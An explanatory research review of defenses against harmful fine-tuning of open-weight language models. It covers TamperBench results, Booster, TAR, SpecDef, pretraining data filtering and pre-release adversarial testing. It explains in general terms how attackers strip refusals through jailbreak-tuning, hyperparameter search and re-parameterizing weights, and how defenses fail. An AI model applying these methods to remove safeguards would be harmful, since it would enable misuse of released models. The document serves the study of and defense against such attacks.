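Qi and colleagues examined two defenses closely. For their TamperBench benchmark, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five defended ones, against nine kinds of tampering, and found an effective attack on every model. Six of the nine fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one manipulates the internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

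For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, they ran 40 trials with different hyperparameters. A search program chose each new configuration based on the results of earlier ones, much as a patient attacker would. Write $H(c)$ for the harmful score after an attack with configuration $c$, $U(c)$ for the score on a test of general ability, and $U_0$ for the general score before the attack. The reported result is the harmful score of the configuration

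$$c^* = \arg\max_c H(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(c) \ge 0.9\,U_0$$

A model that scored 45 percent on the general test before the attack must still score at least 40.5 percent afterwards. When Hossain and colleagues removed this condition, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18 percent on the general test, down from 59 percent before the attack.

With the condition in place, the worst-case harmful scores of undefended models with seven or eight billion weights were between 0.86 and 0.90 out of 1. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a particular framing. It averaged 0.84 across the models. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only an adapter. So an attacker doesn't need a sophisticated method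 if they can search for good settings.

A model can also have a lower harmful score without having better safeguards. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but the two refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

### Defended models under the same search

The five defended models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defenses' developers. Of these, TAR reduced worst-case harmfulness the most, by 0.12. It also refused 38 percent of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model. But it was far less capable even before any attack, scoring about 18 percent on the general test, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model.

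Part of that drop came from the model ignoring the instruction to answer with a letter, which it did 22 percent of the time. When a language model graded the answers by their content, the score rose only to 24 percent. The limit on how much ability an attack could lose is relative to the defended model's score, so an attack on TAR only had to preserve nine tenths of an already low score. An attacker would probably prefer to start with an undefended model of the same size.

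The TAR comparison may also be somewhat unfair. Hossain and colleagues compare the loss of general ability with the figures Tamirisa and colleagues reported for the biosecurity model. If Hossain and colleagues tested that model, they measured refusals in a model trained to lack knowledge rather than to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues then implemented seven defenses themselves and applied each to three models with eight billion weights, mostly using the settings from the original papers. Four of the seven were Booster, TAR, SDD and Targeted Vaccine. The other three were:

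- CRL, which groups the model's representations of harmful prompts together.
- CTRL, which rewrites training data into text that the model finds more predictable.
- RSN-Tune, which trains only the neurons that seem specific to safety.

None of the seven defenses resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and Targeted Vaccine reduced the Llama models' general capability scores from around 40 percent to between 7 and 9 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing, and average harmfulness was still at least 0.70.

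These failures don't all count equally against the original claims. CRL's developers designed it to resist manipulated prompts and internal representations, not fine-tuning. RSN-Tune was meant for harmless fine-tuning, although Hossain and colleagues couldn't find a benefit there either, even with the original code. Models trained with CTRL lost ability, but so did models trained on the same kinds of data without CTRL's rewriting, so the data or training settings may be the cause. Hossain and colleagues had better evidence that their version of Booster worked. In a separate check with Llama-2-7B, it lowered the harmful score after an adapter attack from 0.18 to 0.03.

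### One defense against a weak attack and a strong one

Booster's success in that check is compatible with its failure in the main TamperBench tests. Booster prepares the model for one simulated harmful step and was designed for attackers who control only the fine-tuning data, the same assumption Huang and colleagues make in their survey. The main tests also let the attacker set the hyperparameters.

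To examine this difference, Hossain and colleagues created a weak version of the adapter attack that, unlike the strong version, was limited to 64 steps and to data that was 2 percent harmful. At the batch size used in their main attacks, 16 examples per step, the model would train on only about 20 harmful examples.

For each undefended model, the researchers first searched for the most effective configuration of the weak attack. They then tuned the defense's settings to minimize harm from that configuration. Finally, they searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the tuned model. Because the attack was re-optimized after the defense was tuned, the defense couldn't succeed merely by fitting one known configuration.

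On Qwen3-8B, the tuned version of Booster lowered the harmful score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. It had almost no effect on the strong attack, which didn't have the weak attack's limits. The score after the strong attack was at least 0.82 in every case tested, for both Booster and a simplified version of TAR, with default or tuned settings, on all three models.

The 0.07 is reasonable evidence that Booster works, but someone who read only that number and then released the model's weights would be badly mistaken about the model's safety. The two results apply to different attackers, so a developer needs to know which attacker is likely before deciding which result to rely on.

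A hosted provider might be able to keep its customers close to the weak attack by limiting the number of training steps and filtering uploads to lower the harmful share. Immunization might then deal with the harmful examples that got through. Hossain and colleagues didn't test this combination, and it would be less reliable against harmful data disguised to pass the filter. Once the weights are released, the provider can't limit the steps or filter the data.

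The benefit also varied considerably between models. On Llama-3-8B without chat training, Booster lowered the score after the weak attack only from 0.56 to 0.41. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the simplified TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22. A provider therefore couldn't assume that a result for one model would hold for another, even against the weak attack.

Tuning the defense also made it lower the general score by less in five of six cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, Booster lowered the score by 14 points with default settings and by 8 with tuned ones. Defenders can therefore also benefit from searching for better settings, but in these tests doing so came nowhere near stopping the strong attack.

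The weak attack in this experiment had both fewer steps and a smaller share of harmful data, so we can't tell from the results which limit helped the defense more. A provider deciding between a stricter filter and a shorter training run would need to test them separately.

### Larger models and other safeguards

The 21 models in the main comparison had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Hossain and colleagues also tried a few attacks on two larger models, with 30 trials each. After adapter training on harmful data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmful score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Greater size didn't protect these two models. But neither had an added defense, so the experiment doesn't show whether Booster or TAR would work better at that scale.

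The measure of general ability was also fairly noisy. With a sample of 560 questions, a score of 45 percent has a standard error of about two points. The permitted loss at that level is only 4.5 points, so some configurations may have qualified or failed by chance. This noise could change individual scores slightly, but it is unlikely to explain why attacks succeeded on all 21 models.

A more important limit is that TamperBench's experiments measured refusals. They don't show how hard it would be to teach a dangerous subject to a model that had never learned it, for example because the developer had removed the subject from its original training data. All the fine-tuning attacks also used ordinary supervised training, in which the attacker could choose the data and hyperparameters but did not write a new training objective.

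## Which attackers no defense family claims to stop

Someone who holds a model's weights can choose the data, the hyperparameters and the training objective. Most tests by the defenses' developers did not give the attacker control of all three. Sorting the five families by the attacker's access shows which attackers their claims cover.

The table below uses four marks. "Claimed and tested" means the developers of at least one defense in the family name this attacker and tested the defense against it. "Claimed only" means they name the attacker but did not run that test. "Not addressed" means the defense could still operate, but nobody claims it would help. "Excluded" means either that the defense can't operate because the attacker controls something the defender needs, or that researchers explicitly leave the attacker out. None of the marks indicates whether a defense worked.

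| Family | Data-only access | Configurable hosted access | User-written hosted training | Partly locked weights | Full weight access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data moderation | Claimed and tested | Claimed only | Not addressed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Regularization | Claimed and tested | Not addressed | Not addressed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Post-hoc realignment | Claimed and tested | Claimed and tested | Not addressed | Excluded | Excluded |
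| Immunization | Claimed and tested | Claimed and tested | Not addressed | Not addressed | Claimed and tested, within a budget |
| Tamper resistance | Claimed and tested | Claimed and tested | Claimed only | Claimed and tested | Claimed and tested, within a budget |

The six "excluded" cells are the hardest to dispute, because the provider has nothing to filter, constrain or repair when a user trains on their own machine.

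The second column is harder to fill in. Huang and colleagues' survey assumes that users have no control over hyperparameters, so a strict reader could mark most of this column "excluded". But the defenses would still run if a customer raised the learning rate. *Surgery* and Antibody tested higher rates without claiming to withstand them, and none of the four marks covers that case. Antidote both claimed and tested resistance to changed settings, so its family gets the mark even though the repaired models remained very harmful.

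The mark for moderation depends on the CIFR benchmark, whose attacker can change some settings. But the benchmark's results compare different codes rather than different settings, and its best detector doesn't screen training data.

All the marks in this column concern hyperparameters. OpenAI's customers can also supply a grader for reinforcement learning, but the tests behind these marks did not include one. Attackers are ahead of defenders in reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues list HarmRLVR, an October 2025 attack that uses it to remove safeguards, and describe defenses for preference training as under-explored.

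The "claimed only" label under user-written training is based on one method, SDD, which assumes an attacker who can use any loss function. The claim also covers a customer who writes a loss for a hosted service, since that customer has less power than the assumed attacker.

The mark for partly locked weights belongs to the Unidirectional Safety Gate, whose developers tested the gate but assumed that the lock would hold. How to build such a lock is an open problem. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, discuss three candidates:

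- Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure machines. It needs specialized equipment that many developers could not afford.
- Split deployment keeps some layers on the developer's server. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and researchers don't yet understand how the difficulty grows with its size.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a user run an encrypted model on inputs that only the developer can encrypt. Current systems handle models with tens of millions of weights, while the models in these experiments have billions.

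Casper and colleagues regard all three as stages toward a full release, since a user who can't run the whole model independently doesn't have an open model.

### Attackers with different goals

The same marks can show which harmful outcomes each family is meant to prevent. The first column of this table covers users with no harmful goal.

| Family | Accidental damage | Removing refusals | Recovering removed knowledge | Learning a new harmful ability | Hiding behavior behind a trigger |
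|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data moderation | Claimed and tested | Claimed and tested | Not addressed | Not addressed | Claimed and tested |
| Regularization | Claimed and tested | Claimed and tested | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Post-hoc realignment | Claimed and tested | Claimed and tested | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Immunization | Claimed and tested | Claimed and tested | Claimed and tested | Claimed only | Excluded |
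| Tamper resistance | Not addressed | Claimed and tested | Claimed and tested | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Every family includes defenses meant to preserve refusals, but only two include defenses meant to keep removed knowledge from coming back. The evidence for the latter defenses comes mainly from TAR and one of BECON's experiments.

Moderation's mark under hidden triggers is generous because it again depends on CIFR, whose tuned models answer harmful questions only when the questions are written in a code. The code works much like a trigger, but a secret word in an otherwise ordinary prompt might leave fewer traces for a detector to find. Immunization is marked "excluded" because *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves triggers out.

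Whether tamper-resistance defenses claim to prevent accidental damage is also disputable. SEAM does fine-tune its model on harmless data, but to test whether honest users would trigger the trap, and it does not claim to protect against accidents.

The column for new abilities has the fewest marks. Immunization gets "claimed only" because *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* states that resistance should cover learning "a brand new harmful task" as well as removing safeguards. The experiments behind the other marks mostly start from a model that already has the ability, or once had it. A newer paper that the table doesn't count, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), studies whether a developer can stop a released model from later acquiring a named ability from harmless-looking data, while keeping the model useful for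 everything else. It also notes that earlier defenses for open models mainly preserve refusals or general safety training, which agrees with the table.

### What the tests used as attacks

Even the cells marked "claimed and tested" cover less than the words suggest. Huang and colleagues went through the papers behind 31 defenses and recorded what kind of data each had used as an attack. In 28 of them it was plain harmful examples, plain harmless examples or both, with no attempt at disguise:

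| Attack data in the defense's own experiments | Number of defenses |
|---|---|
| Plain harmless data only | 10 |
| Plain harmful data only | 10 |
| Both | 8 |
| Encoded or otherwise altered data | 3 |

The three exceptions are CIFR, Security Vectors and SafetyLock. The last two are post-hoc repairs that were tested against data meant to shift the model's identity, as well as plainer data.

The ten defenses tested only on harmless data include RESTA, SaLoRA and SafeInstr. Their own experiments are evidence about careless customers but don't show what a malicious one could do. The attacks in the same survey are much more varied, and include harmful examples rewritten to get past a filter and harmless examples chosen because they do unusual damage. Since large providers now screen uploads, a deliberate attacker on a hosted service is likely to use one of these, but the defenses that were tested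 on harmful data were tested on plain harmful data.

Huang and colleagues decline to rank the families from this evidence, because too few defenses were tested against the same attacks. Based on how the families work, they guess that defenses that filter harmful examples or simulate training on them should do better against harmful data. Limits on how far the model can move, and repairs that don't depend on the cause of the damage, should help against both harmful and benign data. This guess is reasonable, but for repairs such as RESTA it is untested on one of the two kinds of data.

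The survey's classification also leaves out the learning rate and the objective, because its attacker controls only the data. Some of the 31 defenses were tested under other settings, so the figure of 28 out of 31 measures how narrow the data was and probably overstates how narrow the tests were overall.

### Full weights and a free choice of training

Judging from the two tables, no defense family has a tested claim to stop an attacker who holds all the weights and freely chooses the hyperparameters and the training objective. SDD's claim is broad enough to include this attacker, but the paper tests the defense only against ordinary fine-tuning.

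BECON and TAR come close to covering these attackers. Both let the attacker vary the hyperparameters within a limited budget, but they test only supervised fine-tuning.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati et al.) provides the best evidence on whether a stronger claim is possible. It proposes a defense, SpecDef, and proves that the defense has a limit. SpecDef greatly enlarges some of the factors by which a layer stretches its inputs, then inserts another layer that cancels the change. The model's answers stay the same, but training becomes unstable.

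A model with two weights shows why. Suppose the answer to an input $x$ is $b\,a\,x$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. SpecDef would multiply $a$ by 10,000 and divide $b$ by 10,000, so the product is still 2. For a squared-error loss with $x = 1$, close to a good fit, the largest curvature is $a^2 + b^2$, and gradient descent is stable only if

$$\eta < \frac{2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

The change lowers this limit from 0.4 to about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. Learning rates above it wreck the model, and many language models learn nothing at rates below $10^{-6}$, according to Rosati and colleagues, so an attacker would have no workable rate left.

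The experiments support this for attackers who train in the normal way. With SpecDef applied at a factor of 10,000 to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned dangerous biology, training broke the model within about a dozen steps at all five learning rates tested. The defense changed standard test scores by no more than about a point, even with far larger factors. Optimizers that adapt to curvature did not get around it either, although they easily undid earlier defenses.

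But the same paper concedes that SpecDef is not secure against someone who recognizes the inserted layers, and the proof goes further. If the defense has raised the largest stretching factor to $M$, an attacker willing to train a model about $k$ times larger can bring it down to

$$M^{1/k}$$

With $M = 10{,}000$, doubling the size reduces the factor to 100, and quadrupling it reduces it to 10. The defender can easily choose a larger $M$, but the $k$ needed to reduce the factor to a given level grows only with the logarithm of $M$. The result covers feed-forward networks and, under further technical assumptions, other common designs. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a defense against determined attackers will have to do something other than slow training.

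In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested other kinds of defense as well and found that every one they evaluated failed once the attacker could choose the training objective. Attackers can also tamper with a model without training it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning remained brittle under methods that need fewer resources and leave the weights unchanged. Anyone with the weights can also prune the model, merge it with another or store its weights at lower precision. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied these changes as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

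As of October 2026, no newer defense is known to have a tested claim of stopping an attacker with all these freedoms.

### Why any claim needs a budget

A claim without a budget would have to be false, for a reason that has little to do with how good the defense is. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define a guarantee in a way that makes the reason easy to see. Let $\tau(\theta; A)$ be the number of updates that attack $A$ needs to bring the harmful loss below some level, starting from the released weights $\theta$. A guaranteed minimum $B$ for a family of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$ must satisfy

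$$B \le \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau(\theta; A)$$

The infimum is the number of updates the fastest attack in the family takes. If three attacks take 5,000, 800 and 60 updates, a developer can guarantee at most 60. Adding a fourth attack can lower this number but never raise it.

An attacker who holds the weights $\theta$ and may use any method can discard them and train a new model from scratch on any data. The time this takes doesn't depend on $\theta$, so no defense can guarantee to delay such an attacker for longer. Strong resistance, the condition that a model stay harmless however long someone trains it, is therefore impossible if the attacker also has unlimited data and computing power.

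Researchers who study attackers with full access mostly accept that defenses will not stop some of them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* relies on compute governance, meaning controls on access to large amounts of computing power, to stop attackers who can train a model from scratch. TAR excludes these attackers too. Rosati and colleagues' work on convergence also excludes distillation, in which an attacker trains a second model to imitate the first.

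The ceiling is often far below the cost of training from scratch, because the attacker can start from somebody else's model. Write $C(\theta)$ for the least it costs to obtain a harmful model of a given ability when the defended weights are available. Then

$$C(\theta) \le \min(C_{\text{scratch}},\ C_{\text{other}})$$

where $C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost of corrupting the cheapest comparable open model. Suppose a defense raises the cost of misusing one model from 200 dollars to 50,000, but an equally capable model without a defense is available for download. The attacker still pays 200 dollars. The defense would make a real difference only if the model is more capable than the undefended alternatives, and other developers could end that advantage at any time.

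Papers usually state an attacker's budget in training steps, which are a poor measure of cost. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They conclude that practical defenses can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", and they doubt that anyone yet knows how to build in enough resistance to matter. Collecting the training data might be a larger obstacle than the computation, particularly for specialist subjects, but they consider this unclear too.

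A budget also needs a list of permitted attacks. Rosati and colleagues say their group's earlier work, including a July 2026 paper on controlling curvature for particular kinds of data, gives guarantees "under specified attack assumptions". Such a guarantee can be valuable, but it covers only attackers who keep to those assumptions.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If an attacker can undo what a developer adds to a finished model, the developer could instead keep dangerous material out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, does this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the data for the main training run. The defense falls outside the five families because it acts before there is a model to immunize. It addresses an attacker who has the full weights and wants knowledge that the model never acquired.

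Casper and colleagues say the filtered models resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, far more than other defenses withstand in outside tests. The filtering took less than one percent of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Several people, including O'Brien and Casper, worked on both papers, so this account is not independent.

Another group's results are also favorable, though much less dramatic. In their work on convergence, Rosati and colleagues counted the steps needed to exceed 60 percent on a test of hazardous biology at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$:

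| Model | Accuracy before attack (%) | Steps to exceed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defense | 48.2 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20.4 | 20 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 40.8 | 126 |

At a third of that rate, the filtered model was still at 47.6 percent after 510 steps. Filtering lasted longest in this comparison, even though its model started with a higher score than ELM's or TAR's. However, the filtered model differs from Llama and is somewhat smaller, and its unfiltered version also learns nothing at the lowest rates in the study, so part of the advantage may come from a model that learns slowly in general. And 126 steps is far fewer than thousands, so the result depends heavily on the attack and on how one measures recovery.

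Rosati and colleagues have since challenged the idea that missing knowledge explains the resistance at all. They argue on theoretical grounds that the knowledge a model contains at release doesn't determine how fast it can learn. Suppose a model outputs $a\,b\,x$ for an input $x$ that is either 1 or −1, and the harmful task is to output $x$. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the task. Yet one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1 and solves the task. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, the output is also always zero, but both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never learns the task.

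They then took the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrote the weights of each in a form that gives the same answers but learns at a different speed. The attack trained each version on biology exam questions for 293 updates, in three runs:

| Version | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) | Median updates to first reach 60% on training questions |
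|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

Rewriting the unfiltered model made it slower to attack than the filtered one. Rewriting the filtered model let it catch up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance is an artifact of the form in which the developers released the weights.

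That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Accuracy on questions the model has trained on can reflect memorized answers, so the new questions are the better test of knowledge, and the sped-up filtered model was still six points behind on those. With three runs and standard deviations of 5.0 and 2.2 points, the gap could be chance, but it could also be a real effect of filtering. The comparison also uses the fast form of the filtered model but the original form of the unfiltered one, while the researchers' own argument implies that an attacker would use the fastest form of each. The runs were also too short to show what happens over thousands of steps. The experiment does establish that a gap in recovery speed between two models is weak evidence of missing knowledge unless the tester has tried to speed both of them up.

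Regardless of this dispute, filtering out information about biological threats doesn't stop a model from using a textbook supplied in its prompt. According to Casper and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could answer questions on the subject when the prompt contained the relevant material. An attacker could therefore connect the model to a search tool instead of training it. The model might be worse than an expert at finding and judging sources, but researchers apparently haven't tested this in large models.

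Filtering also works better for some harms than others. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to produce durable safeguards when it removes a whole area of science or engineering, but not when the aim is to prevent toxic language or preserve refusals. Results are also poor for narrow scientific topics. It is unclear whether filtering could work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The version of filtering that OpenAI applied to its gpt-oss models was ineffective, which suggests that the details of the filter matter a good deal.

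### Attacking the model before releasing it

A developer can also accept that attackers will fine-tune the model, and fine-tune it first to see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model for harm and measured what it could then do in biology and cybersecurity. Huang and colleagues summarize the finding in their survey as a slight increase in the risk from leading open models.

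This kind of testing doesn't itself protect the model, which is partly why its value doesn't depend on the attacker lacking some power. The developer can use all the powers that full access gives, including choosing any objective. If the worst version the developer can produce is no more dangerous than what people can already download, releasing the model adds little risk, even if its refusals are very weak. If that version is much more dangerous, the developer can still decide not to release the model.

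The timing matters because a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The test gives only a lower limit on the danger, however. Write $H(A(\theta))$ for the harm that the model can do after attack $A$. Whatever set of attacks the developer tries,

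$$\max_{A \in \text{tried}} H(A(\theta)) \ \le\ \max_{A \in \text{possible}} H(A(\theta))$$

If a developer's test attack on its own model is weak, the model may be safe, or the developer may have chosen bad settings for the attack. Searching over settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, reduces this problem, and a developer with far more computing power than they had could search much further. The developer would also need training data as good as a serious attacker's, which would be difficult and perhaps dangerous to assemble for biological weapons.

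The comparison with existing models also has a weakness, because each release can be slightly worse than the last and still pass. Small increases in harm could add up to a large one without any developer having made a dangerous decision by this standard. A fixed limit on acceptable harm would avoid this, but developers would have to agree on the limit.

This kind of testing was also rare, at least until recently. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release. Test suites such as TamperBench make testing easier, but none yet covers every way of tampering with a model, and it is not clear which attacks a developer could safely skip.
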